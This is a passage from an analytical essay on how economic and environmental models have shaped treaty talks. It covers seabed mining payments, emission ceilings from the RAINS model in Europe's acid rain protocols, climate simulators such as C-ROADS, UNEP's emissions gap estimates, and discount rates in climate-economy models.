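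This looks like the clash of values that Sebenius allowed for, and it was visible well before the vote. In July 1979 the conference's president, Shirley Amerasinghe, told delegates that their most serious problem was the idea of "common heritage", which industrialised and developing countries interpreted very differently. The MIT model could help them decide what a company should pay the Authority, but not whether the Authority should control the seabed.

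In 1994 governments adopted an agreement that set aside much of the seabed regime, including the production limit and Koh's detailed financial terms. It replaced those terms with general principles, such as that payments should be fair to both sides and within the range of those for similar mining on land. This was close to what the sceptical delegates had wanted in 1978. Kikugawa credits the 1994 changes with making the convention universally acceptable, but the United States has still not joined it.

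### The return of MIT's models

The rates still had to be set under these principles, and the International Seabed Authority, since established, went back to MIT. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022), produced under contract to the Authority, screened a range of payment systems and studied selected ones in detail, estimating their effects on both the Authority and the mining companies. It also considered national taxes, which Koh had not had time to remove from his 1978 results. According to the marine science blog Southern Fried Science, the model uses the familiar method of starting from a hypothetical nodule mine. The blog later reported that an updated version gave lower figures.

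The International Seabed Authority compared four models, including MIT's. Comparison lets delegates see which results depend on one team's assumptions, but it also lets each government quote the model it likes best. Governments have also kept making their own proposals, and the Authority lists a submission from the African Group with different wording for the payment rules.

The talks were still going on in 2026. In March the Authority's Council discussed payments, financial incentives and whether royalties should reflect environmental damage, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026). The Council also discussed an "equalization measure", meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage by paying little tax at home. Delegates were negotiating the payment system again on 16 July (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for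 16 July 2026*, 2026). By then they also had to consider mining outside the convention, where the Authority's rates would not apply. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that members reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the international seabed and discussed whether to ask an international tribunal about the legal consequences of bypassing it.

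## Can a model set the numbers countries accept? Acid rain in Europe

MIT's seabed model estimated the cost of terms that diplomats had written. RAINS had a larger role in the acid rain talks because it produced an emission ceiling for each country, the most contentious part of such a treaty. Readers can compare the ceilings that governments signed with those RAINS calculated, so the talks are an unusually direct test of whether a calculation can determine the terms of a deal.

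### How RAINS works

*Acidification in Europe* (Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, 1987) describes an early version of the model that covered sulphur from 27 countries and ran on a personal computer. Critical loads entered the talks later, and the calculation that includes them has five steps.

1. Estimate emissions. For each fuel in each sector of a country's economy, sulphur emissions are S = E × (c/h) × (1 − a) × (1 − x). Here E is the energy used, c the fuel's sulphur content, h its heat value, a the share of sulphur that stays in the ash, and x the share that pollution controls remove.
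2. Follow the wind. Sulphur dioxide typically stays in the air for a day or two, long enough to cross borders. A table based on weather data gives the share of each country's emissions that lands in each square of a map of Europe. In the 1987 version the squares were 150 kilometres wide.
3. Compare the total deposition in each square with the critical loads of its forests, lakes and other ecosystems.
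4. Price the cuts. Each country can switch to low-sulphur fuel, for example, or fit scrubbers that strip sulphur from flue gas. Ranking these options from cheapest to dearest gives a cost curve for the country.
5. Optimise. The computer searches for the national cuts that meet a chosen deposition target in every square at the lowest total cost for Europe.

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and that 20 per cent of A's emissions and 60 per cent of B's land on a sensitive lake. Cutting a unit costs 1 in A and 1.5 in B. If both countries cut by 30 per cent, the lake receives 24 units less, 6 from A and 18 from B. But keeping one unit out of the lake costs 5 in A (1 ÷ 0.2) and only 2.5 in B (1.5 ÷ 0.6), so the cheapest way to achieve the same reduction is to make all the cuts in B.

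| | Flat 30% cut | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 30, for 30 | 0, for 0 |
| B cuts | 30, for 45 | 40, for 60 |
| Total cost | 75 | 60 |
| Fall in deposition on the lake | 24 | 24 |

The total bill falls by 15, but B's rises from 45 to 60 while A's falls from 30 to zero. If A paid B between 15 and 30, both would be better off than under the flat cut, but the optimisation does not require A to do so.

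Real countries differed at least as much. Alcamo and colleagues calculated two plans that would each have cut European sulphur emissions by 58 per cent. The first put the same controls on every country, which required cuts of 66 per cent from the Soviet Union, 49 per cent from Spain and 36 per cent from the Netherlands. The second was the cheapest way to bring the heaviest deposition in Europe down to a set limit. It required cuts of 79 per cent from the Soviet Union, 90 per cent from the Netherlands and none from Spain.

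### From a flat cut to gap closure

The 1985 sulphur protocol required parties to cut either their emissions or the amount crossing their borders by a flat 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, traces the figure to a "30% Club" that Sweden and like-minded states formed in 1984 and that shamed governments that would not cooperate. Britain, Poland and Spain stayed out of the protocol. All 21 parties reported reaching the target in 1993, according to UNECE (2000), the UN regional commission that hosts the talks.

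In 1988 the convention's governing body decided that the next negotiations on sulphur and nitrogen should start from critical loads, and it asked every party to map its own (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, *Acid rain and air pollution*, 2019). But later RAINS estimates showed that Europe could not get below critical loads everywhere. Even with the best available technology on every source, about 2 million hectares would still receive too much acid.

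Delegates settled on a target called gap closure. They aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between deposition and the critical load. If a square receives 100 units and its critical load is 20, the gap is 80. Closing 60 per cent of that removes 48 units and leaves 52, which is still more than twice the critical load.

Governments were already considering this target in July 1993, when Tim Yeo, a British environment minister, told Parliament that the proposal was to close the gap by 60 per cent, with different cuts for different nations. He said officials would consider "the ranges of figures calculated for each party" in August (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 July 1993 vol 228 c534W*, 1993). Governments signed the second sulphur protocol in Oslo the following June. Down To Earth's *Ban on brimstone* (1994) reported cuts of 87 per cent for Germany and 80 per cent for Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden.

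The treaty's wording is good evidence that some ceilings did not match the model's figures. Under Article 8 of the *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* (1994), any party whose ceiling does not conform to its "calculated and internationally optimized" allocation for closing the gap by 60 per cent must "make every effort" to take on a revised obligation. The drafters would have had little need for this clause if every government had accepted its calculated share.

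The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol covered sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia, and volatile organic compounds, which come mainly from solvents and fuels. That January the negotiators chose a RAINS scenario called G5/2 as their guide. This choice did not bind them to the scenario's level of ambition or its emission ceilings (UNECE 1999).

### How close the signed ceilings came

According to *Integrated Assessment Modelling for the Protocol to Abate Acidification* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1999), existing policies would have cut Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions by 62 per cent between 1990 and 2010. The model's plan, a revised version of the G5/2 scenario, required a cut of 73 per cent. The protocol that governments signed required 63 per cent.

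The table below gives sulphur dioxide emissions in thousands of tons. The last column is the share of the model's extra cut, beyond existing policies, that each government accepted.

| Country | Existing policies | Signed ceiling | Model's plan | Extra cut accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 73 | 50 | 50 | All |
| Czech Republic | 366 | 283 | 283 | All |
| Belgium | 193 | 106 | 76 | 74% |
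| United Kingdom | 980 | 625 | 499 | 74% |
| Germany | 581 | 550 | 463 | 26% |
| Italy | 567 | 500 | 290 | 24% |
| France | 448 | 400 | 219 | 21% |
| Poland | 1,397 | 1,397 | 722 | None |
| Hungary | 546 | 550 | 296 | None |
| Romania | 594 | 918 | 148 | None |
| All Europe | 14,419 | 13,974 | 10,420 | 11% |

Denmark signed a slightly tighter ceiling than the model's. But in 21 of the 36 countries that Amann and colleagues list, the protocol ceiling was no lower than existing policies would have achieved, and the model's plan had required further cuts from 12 of those 21. Even without Romania, whose very loose ceiling lowers the European figure, governments accepted only 22 per cent of the extra cuts in the model's plan. The 15 countries then in the European Union accepted about half of theirs.

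Governments came somewhat closer on the other pollutants, accepting 39 per cent of the extra cut in ammonia, 35 per cent in nitrogen oxides and 32 per cent in volatile organic compounds. Some ceilings match the model's to the nearest thousand tons. Germany accepted ceilings of 1,081 thousand tons for nitrogen oxides and 995 thousand for volatile organic compounds, exactly the figures in the revised scenario. Britain's ceiling for nitrogen oxides also matches, as do Ukraine's for nitrogen oxides and sulphur. So many exact matches are hard to explain unless officials were working from the model. But governments may also have influenced the model, since the modellers took data from them and revised the scenario during the talks.

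The model's plan would have added €8.5 billion a year to the €67 billion cost of existing policies. The protocol added €2.8 billion, about a third as much, but would protect less than a quarter of the additional land that the plan would have protected from acid (2.2 million of 9.5 million hectares). This comparison is rough because the money also reduces ozone and excess nitrogen. Still, it suggests that governments lost some of the plan's efficiency by choosing which parts to accept.

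Many of them probably refused because, as in the example of the lake, a plan that minimises Europe's total bill can leave some countries with a very large share of it. The extra cost of the model's plan came to about 0.7 per cent of Hungary's projected national income in 2010 and 0.3 per cent of Poland's, but only 0.1 per cent of Germany's. In a foreword to the report, a Dutch official writes that many countries would accept only weaker ceilings than they had envisaged when they agreed on a common level of ambition.

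Cost does not fully explain why countries' ceilings differed from the model's. Romania's sulphur ceiling was six times the model's, but its ammonia ceiling was tighter. By RAINS's estimates, this combination would cost Romania more than the model's plan. Romanian officials were probably using different figures.

The European Commission was so dissatisfied with the Gothenburg ceilings that it did not sign, according to Byrne. In 2001 the EU adopted stricter ceilings for its own members, and IIASA reports that the Commission had based its proposal for these on RAINS as well. Because the same model was used in both negotiations, at about the same time and with many of the same governments, it cannot explain why the EU's ceilings were stricter. The EU's stronger institutions probably explain the difference, since the EU can take a member to court for missing a ceiling.

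### Why governments trusted the model

There is good evidence that governments largely accepted the calculation, though they could still refuse to pay for the emission cuts. Hordijk and Amann give much of the credit to IIASA, which scientific organisations in both East and West funded. Its researchers came from many countries, so delegates had less reason to be suspicious than if only Russians or only Swedes had built the model.

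Governments had also supplied much of the model's input, so a government that disputed the results would often have been disputing its own data. The emission figures came from a European inventory and from national information. The data on how pollution travels came from a joint monitoring programme that had started in 1977. Each country could estimate the critical loads of its own ecosystems. By 1999, 24 had done so, and the modellers filled in the rest from a common database. IIASA then reviewed the inputs with each government separately. This process resembles what the joint-construction writers recommend, although scientists built most of the model.

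Delegates took little interest in RAINS until it could optimise, according to IIASA's 2004 documentation of the model. Before that, they could only test one scenario at a time, which did little to help them divide cuts among as many as 48 parties. Optimisation gave each country a figure and a reason for it that did not depend on anyone's bargaining power. The documentation sums up the attitude as "Let's put the facts on the table, we will fight about politics later."

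RAINS was less open and less neutral than this suggests. In *A comparison between the cost curves in the RAINS-model*, the Swedish research institute IVL compared the curves with Sweden's environmental goals and complained of an obvious lack of documentation. IIASA lists several Western environment ministries and the European oil companies' association among the outside funders, but no institution from the former Eastern bloc.

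### The politics inside critical loads

The negotiating record makes it possible to identify some of the political decisions that Patt found inside critical loads.

One choice was which ecosystems to protect. The 1994 target used the critical load of a single ecosystem in each square, the one at the fifth percentile of sensitivity. Byrne says negotiators left out the most sensitive 5 per cent because of cost. Amann and colleagues point out that the target also ignored the less sensitive 94 per cent.

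Another choice was how to measure success. The EU's acidification strategy counted the share of ecosystems below their critical loads, while the 1999 protocol's modellers added up all the acid above those loads. A plan does well on the EU's measure if it brings many lakes from just above their critical loads to below them. Halving the acid in a few badly damaged lakes earns no credit on that measure if they stay above their critical loads, but it earns a lot on the protocol's.

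The choice of starting year also affected the targets. Article 8 of the 1994 protocol measures the gap from deposition in 1990, but Amann and colleagues say the negotiators measured it from 1980. If the square in the earlier example had received 100 units in 1980 and 80 in 1990, closing 60 per cent of the gap would mean a target of 52 units with the 1980 baseline and 44 with the 1990 baseline.

RAINS also left changes to the energy system, such as switching fuels and saving energy, out of the optimisation. IIASA's *Cost-effective Control of Acidification and Ground-level Ozone* (1996) warns that its cost estimates are upper limits, and that such changes could sometimes lower the cost by more than half. Governments that refused an emission ceiling as too expensive may have been relying on estimates that were too high.

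Hordijk and Amann in effect reply by describing years in which negotiators learned from scientists why targeted cuts made sense, and scientists learned from negotiators why equal cuts looked fair. They also stress that governments reviewed the inputs and that anyone could find them online. According to IIASA's documentation, negotiators could set the environmental goals, choose the quantity to minimise and frame the problem, so the policy choices remained theirs.

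To handle uncertainty, the modellers tested how sensitive the results were to errors, excluded extreme cases, and in some versions let extra improvement in one place compensate for a shortfall in another. Gap closure also slightly reduced the effect of errors. With a 60 per cent target, an error of 10 units in a critical load moves the deposition target by only 6. The 1996 report found that some of the most important uncertainties in critical loads made no significant difference to the cheapest plan for closing half the gap.

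This is a good answer on uncertainty but only a partial one on politics, because testing for errors cannot show whether a treaty should protect the most sensitive fish. Yeo's answer to Parliament shows that governments knew about the 60 per cent target, but a delegate could more easily have mistaken the choice of percentile for a technical detail. The estimates were also less stable than they looked. Hordijk and Amann say that 30 per cent of ecosystems received too much sulphur in 1990, whereas the 1999 report says that 16 per cent received too much acid of any kind that year. More countries had submitted their own data by then, which may explain much of the change.

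In 1999, governments agreed to sulphur ceilings so different from the model's that its built-in choices cannot have determined the final numbers. Those choices could have had more influence on the 1994 protocol, which, according to the modellers, followed a RAINS scenario with only minor changes.

### What else cut emissions

The sulphur protocols coincided with other changes that cut emissions. Wettestad (1996) argues in *Acid Lessons* that falls caused by changes such as recession or higher energy prices should not count as successes of environmental policy. Byrne cites scholars who think countries met the 1985 target mainly through de-industrialisation and unrelated changes in energy policy. Grennfelt and colleagues report that emissions in the East did not fall substantially until communist governments and much of their industry collapsed around 1990. After privatisation, Britain's electricity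 companies switched from coal to gas, which contains very little sulphur, largely because gas was cheaper.

RAINS's forecasts included some of this decline. The 1999 calculations assumed that between 1990 and 2010 energy use would fall by 14 per cent in Ukraine, 10 per cent in the Czech Republic and 9 per cent in Russia. Part of the 62 per cent cut expected from "existing policies" therefore had little to do with policy. But the model may have contributed to another part of that cut. *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies* (Schöpp, Amann and colleagues, 1999) made a similar forecast of existing legislation that included the 1994 protocol and EU directives. If that protocol made any country cut more than it otherwise would have, some of RAINS's influence was already in the baseline.

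A later review by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, estimated that countries would meet most of the Gothenburg ceilings by 2010. Many countries were already below their ceilings, often because they had joined the EU, applied its directives or responded to changes in its farm policy. It is therefore much easier to show that RAINS influenced the text of the protocols than that it affected air pollution.

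### The 2012 revision and the current talks

Governments revised the Gothenburg Protocol in May 2012 using GAINS, which succeeded RAINS and also covers greenhouse gases. By then the main concern had shifted from lakes and forests to human health, and the revised protocol covered fine particles for the first time. IIASA gave negotiators five levels of ambition to choose from, each with emission cuts for every country.

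After the deal, IIASA estimated that it would improve air quality less than fully implementing the national laws already agreed. Governments had a better model than in 1994 but still signed ceilings that were, taken together, weaker than their own legislation. One possible reason is that they wanted more countries to join, which undemanding ceilings make easier. AirClim's *Finding new ambition levels* reported during the talks that only 26 of the convention's 51 parties had ratified the 1999 protocol, and that there was a general aim to bring in more of Central and Eastern Europe.

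In December 2023 governments decided to revise the protocol again. Modellers who work with the convention have been linking GAINS to a cost-benefit model, partly because finance ministries find it easier to discuss benefits expressed in money. If negotiators use the results, they will return to the kind of analysis their predecessors gave up in favour of critical loads.

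## Do simulators change what governments promise on climate?

The RAINS model calculated an emission ceiling for each country, which the country could accept or refuse. Climate negotiators have had no equivalent since the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, under which each government chooses its own pledge. The C-ROADS simulator estimates how much warming the combined pledges would lead to, but users have to decide who should do more, so it can affect the pledges only through what people learn from it.

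### How C-ROADS works

In April 2009, delegates at a UN meeting in Bonn complained that they could not compare one another's proposals because every country seemed to use a different base year and different assumptions. In *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations*, Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues (2013) describe how their simulator deals with this problem.

1. Enter the pledges. A user can set a country's emissions relative to a past year, a forecast, its population or the size of its economy. At Copenhagen the United States offered about 17 per cent less than in 2005 by 2020, while China offered to cut emissions per unit of output by 40 to 45 per cent. If China's economy grew to 2.5 times its 2005 size, a 45 per cent cut of this kind would still let emissions rise by 37.5 per cent (2.5 × 0.55 = 1.375).
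2. Add them up. The most detailed version covers 13 large emitters, counting the European Union as one, and puts all other countries into two groups.
3. Follow the carbon as it moves between the air, plants, soils and ocean.
4. Convert concentration into warming. For carbon dioxide (CO2) alone, the model's equations imply an eventual warming of S × log₂(C/C₀), where C is the concentration, C₀ its pre-industrial level and S the warming from a doubling, normally set at 3°C. A rise from 280 to 420 parts per million (ppm) eventually gives 3 × log₂(1.5), or about 1.8°C. The ocean delays this by absorbing heat.

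The calculation takes about a second on a laptop. A user can remove one country's pledge and rerun the calculation to see how much difference that country makes. Across a range of scenarios, the model's projected warming for 2100 came within 0.1°C, on average, of the figures the IPCC published in 2007.

The developers also wanted to correct a common mistake. Many people, including some with scientific training, assume that if emissions stop rising, the concentration of CO2 will stop rising too. Suppose people emit 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and oceans and plants take up about 20 billion. The other 20 billion tonnes stay in the air. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the concentration by 1 ppm, so the concentration rises by roughly 2.6 ppm a year even though emissions are steady. Emissions would have to halve just to stop the rise. They would then have to keep falling, because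 oceans and plants take up less once the concentration levels off.

C-ROADS leaves out the costs of cutting emissions and of climate damage, which Sterman and colleagues considered too contentious. This avoids the disputed assumptions in climate-economy models, but it also means C-ROADS can't help a government that hesitates because of cost, which is probably the more common reason for a weak pledge.

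Deciding what counts as a pledge still takes judgement. In December 2011 the developers calculated that formal pledges would reduce warming in 2100 from 5.0°C to 4.5°C, if emissions stayed flat after each pledge's final year. Including unofficial and conditional proposals lowered the estimate by another 1.0°C, to 3.5°C, which was twice the reduction from the formal pledges alone.

### What the American and Chinese governments did with it

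The US State Department's climate office learned to run the C-ROADS simulator itself and used it to analyse other countries' proposals. Climate Interactive, which developed the simulator with MIT and Ventana Systems, publishes statements from several of the officials involved. Trevor Houser, a State Department adviser, described using it to discuss with other delegations what their offers added up to. An unnamed analyst recalled that the office previously had to move figures between a spreadsheet and a separate climate model, and ended up with graphs that nobody could adjust during a meeting.

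John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, says he used insights from C-ROADS in briefings and memos for the president, and that the American team used them with foreign negotiators before the Paris Agreement of 2015. This is good evidence that the simulator reached senior people, but Holdren doesn't say that it changed any country's offer, including that of the United States.

Tim Wirth, a former senator who worked on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol for the Clinton administration, makes the much stronger claim that C-ROADS "would have yielded a different outcome" there. He does not explain how. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound only developed countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Temperature projections from C-ROADS would have given senators little reason to drop those objections.

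The developers chose which testimonials to publish, and nearly all come from Americans. There is less evidence of Chinese use. Sterman and colleagues report that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing broke the model down by province. This shows that the researchers found the model useful, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government did with the results.

Evidence from outside the C-ROADS team suggests that governments' promises depended mostly on politics. The American offer at Copenhagen matched a bill that the House of Representatives had passed in June 2009, and the government explicitly tied the offer to that legislation. *The Road from Copenhagen*, a conference abstract by the developers, partly blames the failure at Copenhagen on a lack of transparent models that policymakers could use in real time. Yet the same abstract describes how C-ROADS supported the negotiations there.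 Perhaps too few delegations had it, but people were using it in the two countries with the largest emissions.

### What the workshop studies measured

Researchers have tested the simulators much more thoroughly on workshop participants than on negotiators. In the World Climate role-play, participants act as national delegations and negotiate pledges, which a facilitator enters into the C-ROADS simulator. They see the projected temperature and usually have to negotiate again.

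Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Afterward, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and intended to do more about it. The gains were just as strong among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets. Participants whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more eager to act, but gains in knowledge were not associated with greater eagerness to act. This casts some doubt on the idea that correcting a mistake about greenhouse gas concentrations will lead people to promise more.

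A newer simulator, En-ROADS, covers the energy system and lets users try policies such as a carbon price. MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026) describes a study of 949 decision-makers, including state representatives, foreign service officers and executives, in 37 sessions. Participants became better at telling effective policies from popular but weak ones, such as planting trees, and more inclined to act. But only about 32 per cent completed surveys both before and after their session.

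The other participants' answers are missing, so if 80 per cent of those 300 became more motivated, the share among all 949 could be anywhere from about 26 per cent, if nobody else did, to about 94 per cent, if everybody else did. People who enjoyed the session were probably more likely to fill in the second survey. Some of the researchers had also developed the simulator, and the results rely on participants' own reports of their plans and actions.

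The team knows that surveys are limited. Its 2023 abstract, *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, describes a plan to compare what leaders said and did in public before and after using En-ROADS. MIT Sloan's account of the 2026 results covers surveys and interviews but not this comparison. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) wrote that little was known about whether gains in knowledge last or lead to action.

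Studies by other researchers add only a little evidence, because they used different simulators. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* reports promising results in correcting the mistake about emissions and concentrations, but leaves for future research the question of how groups of decision-makers learn. In *Experience in a Climate Simulator*, Choudhary and Dutt (2021) had 160 volunteers in India, none of them bargaining for a government, decide how much to spend on fighting climate change in a simulation.

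Participants in a role-play can promise anything, but a real delegate has instructions from a government whose ministers answer to voters and industries that took no part in the exercise. A session could therefore completely change a delegate's mind without changing the government's pledge. The developers partly accept this. In *WORLD CLIMATE*, Sterman, Franck and colleagues (2015) argue that many countries could not ratify or carry out a binding treaty because public support was too weak. They offer the role-play as a way to build that support, which is plausible, but it would work slowly and its effect on a pledge would be very hard to trace.

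### The triptych method and Europe's Kyoto target

The European Union once used a formula to help divide a climate target among its member states. Early in 1997, the 15 members had to decide what to offer at Kyoto and how to share the effort. The Netherlands, which then held the EU presidency, sought help from researchers at Utrecht University, including Kornelis Blok and Dian Phylipsen. Their triptych method splits each economy into three parts and applies a different rule to each.

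The example below has two invented countries of 10 million people each. Emissions are in millions of tonnes a year, before and after.

| Part of the economy | Rule | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, transport, services, light industry and farming | Everyone converges on 2.5 tonnes per person | 40 → 25 | 20 → 25 |
| Heavy industry | Output may grow (by 20% and 40%), but emissions per unit fall by 25% | 20 → 18 | 10 → 10.5 |
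| Power stations | Demand may grow (by 10% and 50%), but emissions per unit fall by 25% | 40 → 33 | 20 → 22.5 |
| Total | | 100 → 76 (−24%) | 50 → 58 (+16%) |

The same rules require a large cut from one country and allow an increase in the other. This was the method's main political attraction, because a government could defend unequal targets at home without admitting it had bargained badly. The actual rules for power stations were more detailed and set standards for the mix of fuels.

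National officials discussed the calculations in January 1997, and in March ministers agreed on how to divide the effort among their countries. The ministers offered a 15 per cent cut if other industrialised countries did the same, although their national targets added up to only about 10 per cent. At Kyoto the EU accepted 8 per cent, and in June 1998 ministers divided the effort again.

| Country | March 1997 | June 1998 |
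|---|---|---|
| Germany | −25% | −21% |
| Austria | −25% | −13% |
| United Kingdom | −10% | −12.5% |
| France | 0% | 0% |
| Spain | +17% | +15% |
| Greece | +30% | +25% |
| Portugal | +40% | +27% |

Austria's required cut fell by almost half, while the targets for Britain and the three southern members became stricter. A formula applied to a weaker total would normally have relaxed most of the targets. The differences may have arisen partly because the Kyoto target covered six gases and the March offer only three, but changes this uneven suggest that governments were renegotiating country by country.

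The poorer members had also won the main principle, that their emissions could rise, before anyone applied the triptych method. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland were already insisting on this when the European Community promised in 1990 to stabilise its emissions. The researchers gave a justification for that demand and provided ministers with starting figures. The poorer members' bargaining power probably explains why they were allowed increases at all, and the final figures reflect negotiation at least as much as the formula.

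### The expert review before the 1.5°C goal

The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The 1.5°C goal followed an official review of the science, but the dates suggest that the review doesn't fully explain why the goal is in the treaty.

Small island states were already campaigning for a 1.5°C limit on warming at Copenhagen in 2009, because some of them could lose much of their land to rising seas. In 2010 governments instead adopted 2°C as their goal, but agreed to review whether it was adequate and to consider lowering it to 1.5°C. The review was therefore partly a concession to the islands and their allies.

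Between 2013 and 2015, more than 70 experts took part in the review's meetings and answered delegates' questions directly. This was closer to what advocates of joint construction want than a written report alone would have been. The final report, in May 2015, recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit, a "defence line", and keeping warming as far below it as possible. It rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, but acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

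The experts had therefore weakened the case for 2°C without establishing 1.5°C as the right alternative. Their work gave the islands an official document, from a process that every government had approved, to cite against anyone who called 2°C safe. Saudi Arabia's resistance to giving the findings a formal place in the Paris talks suggests that opponents also saw the document's value.

The 1.5°C figure and the political support for it came from a "high ambition coalition" that the Marshall Islands had helped to organise and that included the EU and the United States. By the end of the Paris conference, more than 100 countries supported a reference to 1.5°C. Governments adopted the goal in 2015 and then asked the IPCC for a full report on 1.5°C, which it published in 2018. They had submitted most of their national pledges before the conference began, so the new goal could not have shaped those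 pledges. There is a fair case that the review influenced the treaty's text, but a much weaker case that it influenced what any country promised to do.

### Has measuring the gap raised the pledges?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published a yearly estimate of the emissions gap since 2010. The gap is the difference between emissions in a future year if governments keep their pledges and the emissions consistent with their temperature goal. The first estimate, which included analysis from C-ROADS, put the 2020 gap at 5 to 9 billion tonnes for a likely chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

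UNEP's October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 emissions gap for the 1.5°C goal at 16 billion tonnes. By the previous year's standard it would have been 25 billion. UNEP changed the standard because governments had missed the chance to stay near 1.5°C throughout. The new path starts cuts in 2025 instead of 2020, lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 this century. The change was reasonable, but it made the gap 9 billion tonnes smaller without any government promising more.

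Some evidence suggests that pledges have improved since before the Paris Agreement. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the November climate summit in Antalya, credits governments with reducing expected warming from more than 4°C, according to some projections, to about 2.6°C. This comparison overstates their progress, because the lower figure assumes that they keep every promise. Solar and wind power have also grown faster than optimistic forecasts, which makes it cheaper to promise more whether or not anyone calculates how far pledges fall short.

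The aftermath of the 2021 Glasgow summit is a more direct test. Governments wrote into their decision that their pledges would leave emissions in 2030 almost 14 per cent above the 2010 level, although limiting warming to 1.5°C required a 45 per cent cut from that level. Few decision aids have had their results stated so plainly in an agreed text. Governments also asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year, but the calculation made almost no difference to what they offered next. UNEP found in 2022 that the new pledges reduced projected emissions for 2030 by less than 1 per cent.

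The latest pledges, for 2035, have done little better. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) concluded that they had "barely moved the needle". It projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier, but attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that the 2026 figure was back up to 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, also projects 2.6°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), unchanged from the year before, and describes overall progress as essentially stalled for five years.

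UNEP estimates that the new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while its 1.5°C path requires 45 per cent. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* that the UN climate secretariat estimates a 6 per cent cut by 2035, when roughly 60 per cent from 2019 levels is needed. Different base years explain some of the difference, but in both estimates the pledges would achieve a third or less of the required cut.

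Pledges might have been even weaker without the yearly calculations. Campaigners and opposition politicians can use the figures to embarrass a government. But the gap is calculated for all countries together, so each government can agree that it is too large and still expect others to close it. RAINS at least calculated what Poland's share would be. For an official gap calculation to do the same, someone would first have to decide how to divide the effort between rich and poor countries, which governments have argued about since 1992.

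That argument continued at the Antalya summit, where the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a proposed pact that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on the fossil fuel wording, and say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Governments also failed to agree on guidance for future pledges or on their joint programme for cutting emissions, so both items automatically go on the next summit's agenda.

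## Do climate-economy models build bias into the talks?

Estimates of the emissions gap depend on a modelled path to the temperature goal, which rests on assumptions that people have to choose. C-ROADS avoids many of these choices by leaving out costs. Climate-economy models include costs, so their builders must decide how much weight to give losses a century from now, how much carbon dioxide people will be able to remove from the air, and where emissions should fall first.

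Critics sometimes confuse models designed to answer different questions. Cost-benefit models, such as the economist William Nordhaus's DICE, put a price on the damage from warming and calculate the point at which cutting another tonne of emissions would cost more than the damage it prevents. The final temperature is a result of that calculation. In cheapest-path models, the modellers set a temperature limit in advance and the computer searches for the least expensive way to meet it, much as RAINS did with acid deposition. Most of the scenarios in IPCC reports that meet the Paris goals come from cheapest-path models.

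### The discount rate

Economists convert a future loss into today's money by dividing it by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years counts as about $249 billion today at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and about $7.6 billion at 5 per cent. A government using the lower rate could justify spending 33 times as much to prevent the same damage.

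A standard formula for the discount rate is r = δ + ηg, where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ is how much less someone's welfare counts merely because they live later. Setting δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. Setting δ at 1 per cent, η at 2 and g at 2 per cent gives 5 per cent. Economists can forecast growth, but data cannot establish how much the welfare of a person born in 2100 should count.

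Pindyck's *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) compares two estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of CO2. Nordhaus arrived at $11, while Nicholas Stern's review for the British government recommended policies consistent with more than $200. They used different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the difference to the discount rate, and writes that "there is hardly any need for a model" once someone has chosen that rate.

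He also objects to the equations that turn warming into economic loss, which he says rest on no theory or data. DICE divides output by 1 + π₁T + π₂T², where T is the warming and π₁ and π₂ are numbers the modeller picks. Using a cube instead of the square would be just as defensible. If both versions give a loss of 1 per cent at 2°C, the squared version can give a loss of 8 per cent at 6°C and the cubed version 21 per cent.

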